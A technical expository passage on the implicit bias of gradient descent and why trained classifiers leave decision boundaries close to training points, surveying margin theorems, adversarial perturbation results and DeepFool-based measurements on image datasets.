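x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches the constant c while the denominator grows like ln t, so the boundary approaches 0 at the rate 1/ln t, the same as for a linear classifier. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved this for step sizes up to 0.5 and almost every starting point at which the loss is already below 0.5. The exceptions are those where c is exactly 0 and a few other coincidences that random weights would never produce.

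For example, start with w₁ = 3, w₂ = −1 and both biases (the constants b₁ and b₂) at zero, which gives c = 1, and use a step size of 0.05. The update rules then produce these values:

| Steps | Boundary | Smallest input margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 20,000 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 1 million | 0.078 | 0.92 |
| 1 billion | 0.051 | 0.95 |

The boundary comes within 0.01 of the best position when w₁ − w₂ reaches 100. This difference grows like ln t, so that takes about e^100 steps, multiplied by a factor that depends on the step size and the starting weights. In this example, it takes about 7 × 10^43 steps. A computer taking a billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have brought the boundary only to within 0.017 of the best position.

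The network in this example classifies both points correctly throughout training. The boundary starts in the best possible place, but training on these correctly classified points at first moves it away, by 0.14 in the first thousand steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that this happens with a fixed positive probability under He initialisation, a standard way of choosing random starting weights that sets the biases to zero. For instance, if w₁ starts between 2.7 and 3 and w₂ between −0.5 and 0, then from step 7/η onwards the boundary stays at least 1/(25 + 5 ln(1 + 4ηt)) away from 0.

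They also ran 10,000 trials with He initialisation and a step size of 0.05. Only 2,368 of the networks learned to classify both points, because with zero biases w₁ has to start positive and w₂ negative, which happens about a quarter of the time. All 2,368 reached a balanced state, most within a few hundred thousand steps, so the slow growth of the denominator holds the boundary back. The final |b₂ − b₁| was above 1 in about 10% of them, in line with a calculated probability of 0.101. These runs would need a denominator of 100 or more to get within 0.01.

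Smorodinsky and colleagues call the convergence "prohibitively slow", which is true for anyone who wants the best possible boundary. But in the example above, the smallest input margin never falls below 0.86, and the e^100 steps are needed only to raise it from about 0.95 to 0.99. Training therefore doesn't stall in Rozsa and colleagues' sense, which would leave a point right next to the boundary. Smorodinsky and colleagues also argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, since the same slow dynamics can arise in a small part of them. This is plausible but unproven, and in a larger network the margin could still have much more than a few per cent left to gain.

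### Rescaling the whole gradient

The slow rate has a fairly simple remedy, at least in linear models. Normalised gradient descent divides each step by the length of the gradient, so the steps don't shrink as the examples become more confident. Nacson and colleagues analysed a version that divides by the loss L instead:

new w = old w − η_t × (gradient of L)/L, with η_t = 1/√(t + 1).

With the exponential loss L and inputs no longer than 1, the length of the gradient lies between γL and L, where γ is the largest achievable input margin, so the two versions differ only by a bounded factor. Nacson and colleagues proved that the input margin then approaches its maximum at the rate log t/√t. Smorodinsky and colleagues give the method's rate as 1/t, which is faster than the rate in this theorem. Leaving constants aside, after a million steps 1/log t is about 0.07 and log t/√t is about 0.014; after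 a trillion, they are about 0.036 and 0.00003.

Dividing by the loss multiplies every example's contribution by the same number, so a confident example has just as small a share of the update as before. The extra speed comes entirely from the longer steps. They make w grow roughly like √t instead of log t, so the effect of the starting point becomes negligible much sooner. In linear models, then, the boundary moves slowly because the gradient as a whole shrinks, not because confident examples have a smaller share of it than others.

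In the two-neuron example, if we divide each update by the loss and keep η at 0.05, w₁ − w₂ grows by exactly 0.05 per step. It starts at 4, so it reaches 100 after 1,920 steps, compared with 7 × 10^43 without the division. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that steps this aggressive can overshoot in non-linear networks or switch ReLU neurons off permanently. Either problem could occur in a larger network, but neither occurs here because, once the neurons have specialised, each update only strengthens a neuron's response to its own point.

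Nacson and colleagues also tried the method on image classifiers, computing each gradient from the whole training set. For a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 ReLU units on MNIST, test error was 1.91% with ordinary gradient descent and 1.4% with the normalised version. The training loss levelled off early with ordinary gradient descent but kept falling with the normalised version. For a 28-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, normalisation reduced test error from 9.90% to 6.93%, but the usual training method for that network, which uses small batches, momentum and weight decay, gave 4.45%. The experiments did not measure input margins, so they are only indirect evidence that the boundary moved farther from the training images.

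### A bias trained like any other weight

Even a linear classifier that has fully converged can have its boundary much closer to the training points than necessary. The classifiers in the theorem had no constant term. In practice, most classifiers add a bias b to the score so that the boundary need not pass through the origin, and they train it like any other weight, as if every input had one extra coordinate that was always 1. As Soudry and colleagues point out, training then maximises the margin in this extended space. It finds the w and b that give every example a logit margin of at least 1 and make

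‖w‖² + b²

as small as possible, whereas an ordinary support vector machine minimises ‖w‖² and lets b be whatever it needs to be. The distance from the boundary to the nearest input depends only on ‖w‖, so keeping b small can cost input margin.

Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, worked out how much. Their result is easiest to see with two training points in the plane, (11, 1) in class +1 and (9, 1) in class −1. The best boundary is the vertical line through 10, which is a distance of 1 from each point. Writing w = (w₁, w₂), training has to satisfy

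11w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 1 and 9w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ −1.

Subtracting the second condition from the first gives w₁ ≥ 1, and the cheapest choice is w₁ = 1, which forces w₂ + b = −10. The vertical line corresponds to w₂ = 0 and b = −10, at a cost of 1 + 0 + 100 = 101. Splitting the −10 equally between w₂ and b costs only 1 + 25 + 25 = 51, and no other split is cheaper. So training converges to w = (1, −5) and b = −5, and the input margin is

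1/‖w‖ = 1/√26 ≈ 0.196.

This boundary still passes midway between the two points, but its slope is only 1/5, so it runs close to both of them. The shortest way for an attacker to cross it from (11, 1) is to move to about (10.96, 1.19). Nearly all of that change is in the second coordinate, which is the same for both training points and so gives no information about the class.

The second coordinate gets a large weight because it is 1 for every example, just like the extra coordinate that feeds the bias. The updates can't tell the two apart, so w₂ and b change by equal amounts at every step. Nar and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises this. Suppose there are several perpendicular directions along which all the training points have the same coordinate, Δ₁ along the first, Δ₂ along the second, and so on. Every update then changes the weight along direction k by Δ_k times as much as it changes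 the bias, and in the limit that weight is Δ_k × B, where B is the final bias. These weights make w longer without helping to separate the classes, so the input margin is at most

1/√(1/γ² + B²(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + …)),

where γ is again the best achievable margin, and the scale of w and B is set so that the closest scores of the two classes differ by 2. In the example γ = 1, B = −5 and Δ₁ = 1, which gives 0.196 again.

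Having more of these shared directions doesn't necessarily make the problem more likely. Nar and colleagues suggest it does, because the sum of the Δ² terms grows, but the final bias also depends on the number of directions. If the two points had 99 extra coordinates equal to 1, training would spread the −10 over a hundred numbers, −0.1 each. The input margin would then be about 0.71, much larger than with a single extra coordinate.

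To connect the theorem with neural networks, Nar and colleagues examined the features that a network passes to its last layer, which acts as a linear classifier. They trained a four-layer convolutional network to tell planes from horses in CIFAR-10. With momentum, the features of the training images varied in only two dimensions out of 84. With Adam or batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside the network), about 20 dimensions captured almost all the variation. The features were therefore nearly constant in many directions, as the theorem requires. But the theorem predicts a loss of margin only if the constant values are not zero, and low-dimensional features can have constant values of zero. The theorem also concerns distances between features, and a short distance between features can correspond to a short or long distance between images.

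One way to correct for the offset is to centre the data by subtracting the average of all the training points from each one. The two points become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), training converges to w = (1, 0) and b = 0, and the input margin rises from 0.196 to 1. In the general case, any coordinate that is the same for every point becomes zero after centring, so every Δ in the bound disappears. Nar and colleagues instead propose differential training, which applies the loss to differences between examples of opposite classes and so cancels any shared offset. An ordinary support vector machine doesn't need centring because its boundary moves with the data.

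Even after centring, the penalty on b² can pull the boundary towards the origin when the classes are unbalanced. For instance, if five examples of class −1 are at −1 on a line and one example of class +1 is at 5, the average is already zero and the best boundary is at 2, three units from both classes. Training instead converges to w = ½ and b = −½, which puts the boundary at 1, only two units from class −1.

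## Why a maximum margin in a network's weights can still leave inputs near the boundary

If a linear classifier trains for long enough, its boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest training example, apart from the complication with the bias. Longer training does not necessarily move a neural network's boundary away from nearby examples in the same way. Training does increase a kind of margin in many networks, but this margin is measured relative to the size of the network's weights. A network can have a large margin by this measure and still have its boundary close to every training example.

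### The margin that training increases

The theory covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed number L. ReLU networks without biases are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers, and a two-layer network remains homogeneous if its hidden neurons have biases. Scaling up the weights therefore raises every logit margin without moving the boundary. To remove this effect, Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, divided the smallest logit margin in the training set by the size of the weights:

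normalised margin = smallest logit margin / ‖θ‖^L.

They proved that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is correct, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and the difference between the two versions shrinks to zero. The proof applies to cross-entropy and other losses with an exponential tail. For ReLU networks it also assumes gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights grow without limit, and any direction they approach is that of a KKT point of the following problem:

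make ‖θ‖² as small as possible while giving every training example a logit margin of at least 1.

Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional Convergence and Alignment in Deep Learning*, added that the weights do settle on a single direction.

Unlike in the linear case, a KKT point of this problem need not be even a local optimum. More seriously, a small ‖θ‖² doesn't imply a large input margin. In a linear classifier, the length of the weight vector is also the slope of the score. In a network, ‖θ‖² is the sum of all the squared weights, but the slope at an input depends on how the active neurons combine. A thousand neurons with tiny weights add little to ‖θ‖², but if they all respond to the same small change in the input, the score changes quickly.

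Lyu and Li were more optimistic about long training. In a fully connected ReLU network, the normalised margin is a lower bound on the Euclidean input margin, so increasing it raises the guaranteed minimum distance to the boundary. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 epochs. The normalised margin was still rising at the end, but had reached only about 0.00018 with a fixed step size and 0.0012 when they increased the step size as the loss fell. The distance to the boundary also increased noticeably for both training and test images. This is evidence that training past perfect accuracy can help, but the guaranteed minimum can rise even while the actual distance falls.

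### One perturbation for every training point

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, found a setting in which unlimited training leads to a vulnerable network even though a robust one exists. They considered two-layer ReLU networks, with biases on the hidden neurons, and made three assumptions about the training data:

- There are m points in d dimensions, each of length √d, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1.
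- Each of the two classes contains at least a fixed share of the points.
- The number of points is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest inner product, ignoring sign, between any two of them.

The last condition means that the points must be few and nearly at right angles to each other.

The robust network has one hidden neuron per training point. If the points are exactly at right angles, the neuron for point x_j outputs

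max(0, 2(x_j · x)/d − 1),

which is 1 at x_j and 0 at every other training point. The network adds the outputs of the neurons for class +1 and subtracts those for class −1. An attacker who makes a small change to x_j can affect only that point's own neuron, because the others stay at zero until the input has moved a distance of √d/2 towards their own points. More generally, if no inner product is larger than a fraction r of d, changing any training point's label takes a perturbation longer than (1 − r)√d/4.

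The network that training finds is much easier to fool. Take the sum of all the training points, each multiplied by its label:

u = y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_m x_m.

Vardi and colleagues proved that, at any KKT point, there is a small number η such that subtracting ηu from any positive point gives it a score of −1 or lower, and adding ηu to any negative point gives it a score of 1 or higher. When the classes are balanced, the length of ηu is at most a constant times √(d/m). The result holds for any width and any starting weights, provided training reaches a low enough loss. The same perturbation, with its sign set by the class, works on every training point. Because it depends only on the training data, it also changes the classifications of every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow could converge to on those points. In practice, researchers have found both single perturbations that change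 the labels of many images and perturbations that carry over from one network to another.

When d = 10,000 and the points are exactly orthogonal, the theorem allows up to 3,333 points. Each has length 100, and any two are 141 apart. By the general bound, the robust network withstands perturbations of length 25, and in this exactly orthogonal case it withstands any shorter than 50. For the learned network, if the classes are balanced, the constants in the proof give a perturbation of length 8.7 that takes a positive point's score from 1 to −1 or lower. The boundary must therefore be closer still, within about 4.6. Spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates, a perturbation of length 4.6 changes each one by 0.046.

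Vardi and colleagues explain the result by comparing their robust network with one that has no biases. A third network, with one hidden neuron per class, makes the pattern clearer. All three networks give each of the 3,333 points a logit margin of exactly 1. The sums of squared weights below are the smallest achievable by rescaling each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights without changing its contribution.

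| Network | Sum of squared weights | Normalised margin | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per point, with biases | 6,667 | 0.00015 | 50 |
| One neuron per point, no biases | 67 | 0.015 | 2.4 |
| One neuron per class, no biases | 1.6 | 0.61 | 1.7 |

The network with the smallest normalised margin has by far the largest input margin. Its biases keep each neuron at zero near other neurons' points, but they account for about half of its squared weights and, together with the matching outgoing weights, make the total a hundred times larger. Removing the biases leaves every neuron exactly at its threshold for all the other training points, so the slightest movement towards a neuron's own point switches it on. An attacker can then move a positive point 0.06 towards each of the roughly 1,666 negative points. These movements are at right angles to each other, so their combined length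 is only 2.4, but the outputs of the 1,666 neurons add up to 1, enough to cancel the point's score.

In the network with one neuron per class, each neuron's incoming weights are proportional to the sum of the points in its class. The input margin is √(d/m), where m is the total number of training points, so each added point brings the boundary closer to all the others. With one point in each class, the boundary is halfway between them, 70.7 from each. With 200 points in total it is 7.1 away, and with 3,333 it is 1.7 away.

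### How the training points create the vulnerable direction

The proof shows what each training point does. At a KKT point, the incoming weights of a hidden neuron j are a sum of training points:

w_j = v_j × sum over i of λ_i y_i s_ij x_i.

Here v_j is the neuron's outgoing weight, and s_ij is 1 if the neuron is active on point i, 0 if it is inactive, and between 0 and 1 if it is exactly at its threshold. The coefficient λ_i is never negative and is zero unless point i has a logit margin of exactly 1. Late in training, the weights point in nearly the same direction as the updates, so λ_i is in effect proportional to the example weight of point i.

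Vardi and colleagues first showed that every training point has a logit margin of exactly 1, so all the training points are support vectors. If a point had a larger margin, its coefficient would be zero, and its score would have to come from the other points, whose inner products with it are small. One of those points would therefore need a very large coefficient. But that would give it a margin above 1 as well, so its coefficient would have to be zero, which is a contradiction.

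They then considered what happens when an attacker subtracts a multiple of u from a positive point. In the input weights of a neuron with a positive outgoing weight, positive training points have a plus sign and negative ones have a minus sign, as in u. Subtracting u therefore lowers the neuron's input, and its output can't rise. A neuron with a negative outgoing weight has the opposite signs, so its input rises. Some of these neurons may start out inactive, so part of the perturbation is used to bring them to their thresholds, and the rest increases their outputs and lowers the score. The attacker can exploit these neurons because they can't be too weak, since they have to give all the negative training points a logit margin of 1.

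This mechanism differs greatly from evolutionary stalling, which depends on correct examples losing their influence. In this theorem, every training point is correctly classified and has a tiny example weight, but all of them still contribute to the solution. Their combined influence keeps the boundary close to them, and the vulnerable direction is their sum. Training for longer doesn't move the boundary away, since the theorem describes the limit of infinite training.

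The experiments go somewhat beyond the theorem. Vardi and colleagues drew random points in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, gave them random labels, and trained on as many as d^1.5 of them, or about 31,600 in 1,000 dimensions. They increased the step size during training to avoid the logarithmic slowdown and stopped when the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. In every setting, at least 92% of the points had logit margins within 10% of the smallest. A single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the labels of all of these points. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. So the limit on the number of points seems to come from the proof method, at least for random data.

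Image datasets are much further from meeting the theorem's assumptions. The theorem covers two training images only if the cosine of the angle between them is below about 1/6, and for ten images the limit is about 1/30. Raw images have no negative pixel values, so their cosines are usually much larger. MNIST also has 60,000 training images, which is too many for them all to be nearly orthogonal in 784 dimensions. Vardi and colleagues proved a version that applies the conditions only to the points with the smallest logit margin, which would help if there were few of them. However, Haim and colleagues reported in 2022 that a large portion of CIFAR-10 has the smallest margin. The theorem shows that maximising a margin in the weights can produce adversarial examples, but it doesn't establish that this causes them in image classifiers.

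### Clusters and new inputs

Vardi and colleagues' theorem covers only training points. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to new inputs by replacing individual points with clusters. Each input comes from one of k clusters, and all inputs in a cluster have the same label. The cluster centres have length √d, where d is the number of input dimensions, and are nearly at right angles to one another. Points within a cluster can be very similar, so the training set can contain many more than d points.

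They proved that if the training set is somewhat larger than the number of clusters, and gradient flow reaches a low enough loss, the network converges to a solution that classifies new inputs accurately. This holds however many neurons the network has, so a very wide network doesn't overfit badly. But a perturbation much shorter than √d changes the network's answers on new inputs, even though some two-layer network can withstand perturbations of length proportional to √d. As before, the same perturbation works on many inputs and carries over between networks. The same tendency in training therefore produces both the accuracy and the vulnerability.

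Clusters are a more realistic model of images than nearly orthogonal points, since pictures of the same kind of object resemble each other. The theorem's exact conditions are still demanding. Frei and colleagues allow random noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 in each coordinate, but at that level their inequality can't hold for even two clusters unless the inputs have more than a million dimensions. With noise of 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions, the inequality allows up to 26 exactly orthogonal clusters. These limits probably reflect the constants in the proof more than when the effect occurs, but they mean the theorem doesn't apply directly to any standard image dataset.

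### Feature averaging

Theorems about KKT points give little information about what the hidden neurons learn. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured that, with very small starting weights, each important neuron learns the average direction of all the clusters in one class. Such a network is the table's network with one neuron per class, but with cluster centres in place of training points. They rescaled the inputs so that the cluster centres have length 1. At this scale, the boundary is about 1/√K from a typical input, where K is the total number of clusters. The best possible distance is √2/2, or about 0.71, half the distance between two centres.

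Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved a version of the conjecture for gradient descent with ordinary steps. They train only the hidden layer of a two-layer network. The cluster centres are exactly orthogonal, the two classes contain similar numbers of clusters, and the starting weights are small. Under these conditions, each hidden neuron's incoming weights approach a nearly equally weighted average of cluster centres, which they call feature averaging. Unlike the KKT results, their analysis covers a finite amount of training, so the vulnerability doesn't depend on a limit that a real network would take far too long to reach.

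The sum of squared weights suggests why a network might use one neuron for the average of several clusters instead of a separate neuron for each. Suppose a class has five clusters whose centres are perpendicular and have length 1, and measure a neuron's strength by multiplying its outgoing weight by the length of its incoming weight vector. Without biases, five separate neurons need a total strength of 5 to give every centre a score of 1. A single neuron pointing in the average direction needs a strength of only √5, or about 2.2, because it adds to the score of all five centres. Both networks classify the clusters correctly, so accuracy on ordinary inputs gives no reason to prefer the separate neurons.

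Averaging also begins too early for stalling to explain it. Min and Vidal describe two phases of training from very small weights. The neurons first change direction while their weights remain tiny, and the weights later grow enough to fit the data. In the early phase, all the scores are close to zero, so every example weight is close to ½. Each ReLU neuron that adds to the score for class +1 turns towards the sum of the positive points that activate it minus the sum of the negative ones, all counted equally. The neurons therefore start to average before the network is confident about any example. But this account depends on the small starting weights. Min and Vidal's simulation used a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷, far smaller than usual.

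The size of the effect also depends on the number of clusters. With ten clusters, averaging reduces the distance to the boundary from 0.71 to 0.32, so an attacker still has to make a change about a third as long as the input. There would have to be about 400 clusters for a change of 5% of the input's length to be enough. This could explain imperceptible perturbations of images only if a class contained a great many distinct features and the network combined them much as it combines clusters. Li and colleagues think something like this happens in deep networks, perhaps in a more complicated form than a simple average, but their theorem doesn't show it.

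They also found a remedy in the simple setting, which is to train the network to predict which cluster an input comes from instead of just its class. The network can then no longer treat all the clusters in a class alike. Li and colleagues proved that a two-layer network trained this way learns the individual clusters, and that combining its outputs gives a two-class classifier with the best possible robustness, up to a constant factor. Finer labels also improved robustness in their experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Since the inputs and the loss function can stay the same, the boundary's position depends on which distinctions the labels make as well as on how much each example counts. Finer labels are unlikely to be a complete solution for images, though. Szegedy and colleagues' networks had a separate label for each of the ten digits, and small perturbations still made them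 misclassify every training image.

### Changing the activation or the optimiser

If averaging makes the network vulnerable, a different activation function might discourage it. Min and Vidal replaced ReLU with a polynomial version, pReLU, in which a neuron with incoming weights w outputs

max(0, w · x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ReLU output by the cosine of the angle between x and w, raised to the power p − 1. A neuron that points at a cluster centre keeps its full ReLU output at that centre, but one that points at the average of five orthogonal centres has a cosine of only 1/√5 with each, so with p = 3 its output falls to a fifth of the ReLU value.

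This reverses the earlier comparison of strengths. With p = 3, the averaging neuron needs a strength of about 11.2 to serve the five clusters, while five separate neurons still need only 5. The two options tie at p = 2. Min and Vidal's argument is about the early phase of training, but it is consistent with this. They proved, for a simplified dataset containing only the cluster centres, that neurons near the average direction stay there when p = 1, and that neurons that start away from it get no closer when p is 3 or more.

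The new activation also makes it harder for an attacker to exploit many neurons at once. Suppose each neuron responds to one cluster, and the attacker spreads a perturbation of length r evenly over n clusters of the opposite class. The input then moves r/√n towards each cluster. The outputs of ordinary ReLU neurons add up to r√n, which can be large even if r is small. With p = 2 they add up to r², and with p = 3 to r³/√n, so spreading the perturbation doesn't help the attacker.

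Min and Vidal proved that a classifier built from separate pReLU neurons, with p at least 2, withstands almost any perturbation shorter than √2/2 when the clusters are tight enough. They did not prove that training finds this classifier. But in simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, networks with p = 3 learned every cluster centre, while networks with p = 1 learned only the two class averages. The networks with p = 3 were also much more robust.

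The results on images are encouraging but less conclusive. Min and Vidal trained networks with 500 hidden neurons to classify MNIST digits as even or odd, so that each digit formed a natural cluster within its class. After they subtracted the average image, pictures of the same digit tended to be positively correlated, and pictures of different digits had small or negative correlations, which is fairly close to the cluster model. Robust accuracy against an adaptive version of PGD increased with p, and accuracy on unperturbed images was slightly higher for p above 1 than for ordinary ReLU. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain the improvement. The pReLU networks were also more robust when classifying all ten digits. Min and Vidal warn that a very large p drives the gradients to zero for almost all inputs, which slows training. Vanishing gradients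 can also weaken a gradient-based attack, so results at high p need confirmation from attacks that don't rely on gradients.

The choice of optimiser can have a similar effect. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared gradient descent with Adam on three clusters in a plane. One class had a single cluster on the left, and the other had two on the right, one above the other. The best boundary bends around the single cluster. They proved that gradient flow aligns all neurons with the horizontal axis, which gives a straight boundary, whereas a simplified version of Adam learns to use both coordinates and bends the boundary.

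Their proof uses a linear loss, under which the example weight is 1 at every margin, so the examples never lose influence. Gradient flow still does not use the second coordinate. Gradient starvation can't be the cause, because it requires example weights to fall. The proof assumes unlimited data and a very simple network, but the researchers saw the same contrast between the two optimisers with finite data. In an MNIST task with a misleading coloured patch, Adam also gave larger margins overall than ordinary small-batch gradient descent. Since many networks are trained with Adam, theorems about gradient flow may not describe the solutions those networks reach.

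### Directions in which the data never vary

Another result is closer to what Rozsa and colleagues had in mind. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) studied training data that lie within a flat subspace of the input space, like points on a sheet of paper in a room, so that the data have no component in ℓ of the d dimensions. They trained only the hidden layer of a two-layer network, starting from He initialisation.

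Every update adds multiples of training points to a neuron's incoming weights. Since the training points have no component at right angles to the subspace, the weights in those directions keep their random starting values throughout training. These leftover weights give the score a slope that has nothing to do with the classes. Melamed and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the slope at right angles to the subspace is at least

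√(kℓ/(2hd)),

where k of the h hidden neurons are active. If half the neurons are active and the data vary in only 216 of 3,072 dimensions, this is about 0.48. A logit margin of 5 would then correspond to an input margin of roughly 10 or less, while an input with coordinates of size 1 would have a length of about 55.

A steep slope at one point doesn't guarantee that the score will reach zero, so they also proved that a suitable perturbation exists. Their bound on its length is fairly loose. With the same 216 dimensions and a quarter of the neurons both active and lowering the score, the bound is about 47 for a logit margin of 1, which is almost as long as the input. The theorem also requires so many unused dimensions that a network for CIFAR-10-sized images could have at most eight hidden neurons. It is useful mainly because it shows that, for a given logit margin, the perturbation needn't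 grow as the number of dimensions increases, whereas the length of a typical input grows like √d.

Real images satisfy the subspace assumption only approximately. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 153 do in MNIST. The remaining 5% is spread over thousands of directions in CIFAR-10 and hundreds in MNIST. Training changes the weights in these remaining directions, but probably slowly, because the images vary little along them.

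In this setting, the boundary stays near the data because the training examples have no influence on the unused directions. This is true of misclassified examples too, so correct classification isn't the cause. Smaller starting weights and a large enough penalty on the weights both directly reduce the leftover slope, and Melamed and colleagues showed that either can make the network much more robust to perturbations in these directions.

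However, the falling example weights matter here. Without a penalty term, training can't reduce the leftover slope, so it can push the boundary away in the unused directions only by increasing the logit margins. These margins keep growing as long as training continues, so unlimited training would eventually solve this particular problem, but with cross-entropy they grow only logarithmically.

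## How the distance from training points to the boundary changes during training

The theorems about linear and two-layer networks describe idealised training. Researchers can test whether correctly classified examples stay close to the boundary in ordinary networks by pausing training at intervals and estimating the input margins of a sample of images. These measurements partly support the third claim in the stalling hypothesis. Newly correct images start out next to the boundary, but the margins of images that were already correct change as training continues.

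### Estimating the input margin with DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, designed an attack that looks for the shortest perturbation that changes a network's answer. It treats the network as a linear classifier, for which the distance to the boundary has an exact formula, and corrects the error by repeating the calculation:

1. For each rival class, calculate the gap between the predicted class's score and the rival's, and the gradient of that gap with respect to the input.
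2. Divide each gap by the length of its gradient. This is how far away the tie with that rival would be if the scores were linear.
3. Choose the rival with the nearest tie and move the input that far, straight down the gradient of the gap.
4. If the predicted class has changed, stop. Otherwise, repeat from the new position.

The estimated input margin is the length of the total movement. Since the steps often end exactly on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthened the final perturbation by 2% to make sure the point crossed it. In their experiments, DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds.

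As with any attack, the distance DeepFool finds is an upper bound, because the boundary may be closer in a direction it doesn't search. Suppose the logit margin at a point (a, b) is 3 − a − 2b², and the attack starts from (0, 0). The margin's slope in the b direction is zero there, so DeepFool moves only along a and reaches the boundary at (3, 0), a distance of 3. But the boundary also passes through about (0.25, 1.17), which is about 1.2 from the starting point.

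DeepFool gives a tighter bound than some other attacks. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested, its perturbations were roughly a fifth to a third as long as those from the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step that changes every pixel by the same amount. They were also slightly shorter than those from Szegedy and colleagues' method, which took far longer to run.

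A loose bound on the distance can even show the wrong direction of change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for several extra epochs on images perturbed with the fast gradient sign method. Robustness measured with DeepFool fell after the first extra epoch. Measurements with the fast gradient sign method did not show this decline and overstated the effect of the extra training.

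*The Missing Margin* (2023) describes a more direct calculation. For each class other than the predicted one, it searches for the nearest point where the two classes have equal scores, then keeps the shortest of these distances. Most studies that measure the distance during training use DeepFool instead.

### The fall in distance after the first epoch

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, trained convolutional and fully connected networks with the cross-entropy loss. Their main results come from a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing, and a fully connected network trained on MNIST gave similar results. They ran DeepFool on 1,000 randomly chosen training images and 1,000 test images at each of 40 epochs. If DeepFool failed to find a small perturbation, they added random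 noise to the image and tried again.

Before training, the images were very close to the boundary. The average distance jumped after the first epoch, then fell quickly for several epochs and more slowly after that. On MNIST, the training and test errors were almost zero soon after the start, but the distance kept falling slightly. Training images were no farther from the boundary than test images. The distance followed the same pattern when Mickisch and colleagues measured it by the largest change to any single pixel. They report that longer training did not change these findings.

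Mickisch and colleagues found evidence against two possible explanations for the falling distance. The distance fell while the test error was still improving, which is evidence against overfitting. The same architectures kept larger distances with adversarial training, which suggests that the networks were not too small to combine accuracy with large distances. The adversarial training replaced half the images in each batch with images perturbed by PGD. On MNIST, the average Euclidean distance then rose slightly during training and was nearly twice as large as with ordinary training. On Fashion-MNIST, it still fell a little, but the fall started later and the distance stayed higher than with ordinary training.

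Misclassified images were closer to the boundary on average than correctly classified ones, and they got closer as training went on. Most images misclassified in one epoch had also been misclassified in the previous one, so the boundary was approaching largely the same images. When the boundary crossed one of them, that image became correctly classified with almost no input margin. This agrees with Rozsa and colleagues' description of an example that has only just become correct.

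The evidence comes from small networks and easy datasets. The paper's abstract also mentions CIFAR-10, but Mickisch and colleagues marked the paper as work in progress and left the CIFAR-10 results and a description of the architectures for a later version. They recommended checking the distances with other attacks or with formal verification, which can provide lower bounds on them.

### Do correct images stay where they were?

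If correct examples stall, an image's distance to the boundary should stay roughly constant after the network gets it right. The average distance among correct images could still fall, because newly correct images start out close to the boundary. For example, if 800 correct images are at a distance of 1 and another 100 become correct at a distance of 0.1, the average falls to 0.9 even though the original 800 are as far from the boundary as before.

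Mickisch and colleagues acknowledged this effect but concluded that it could not explain the whole fall, because the distances of correct images shifted downwards in general. The MNIST result supports this conclusion. The overall average includes both correct and misclassified images, so it doesn't change merely because an image switches groups. If 2% of the images were misclassified and were closer to the boundary than average, moving the boundary right up to all of them would lower the overall average by less than 2%. The visible fall on MNIST therefore probably came mostly from images that were already correct.

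The decision boundary can move closer to an image even as the network becomes more confident about that image. This happens when the slope of the logit margin grows faster than the margin itself. The distance is approximately the margin divided by the slope, so if the margin rises from 2 to 8 while the slope rises from 1 to 8, the distance falls from about 2 to about 1, even though the loss falls from 0.13 to 0.0003.

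The third claim is too weak in one respect, because the boundary moves towards correctly classified images. Small gradients might explain why these images don't push the boundary away, but not why it moves closer. In the two-neuron network, training also moved the boundary away from its best position after both points were classified correctly.

Xu and colleagues derived a formula for the speed at which the boundary moves relative to a single image. It depends on what an update does at the nearest boundary point. If the update raises the score of the image's class there, relative to its closest rival, that point is now on the correct side and the boundary has moved away from the image. For ordinary gradient descent with two classes and Euclidean distance, combining this formula with the example weights gives

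change in input margin ∝ (1/‖g‖) × average over training examples i of [weight of i × (∂m_i/∂θ · ∂m̂/∂θ)].

Here m_i is the logit margin of example i, m̂ is the margin at the nearest boundary point, and g is the gradient of m̂ with respect to the input. The image's example weight appears in only one term of the average. When that weight is tiny, the other examples determine which way the boundary moves, so the boundary can still move even though the image's own contribution to the gradient is small.

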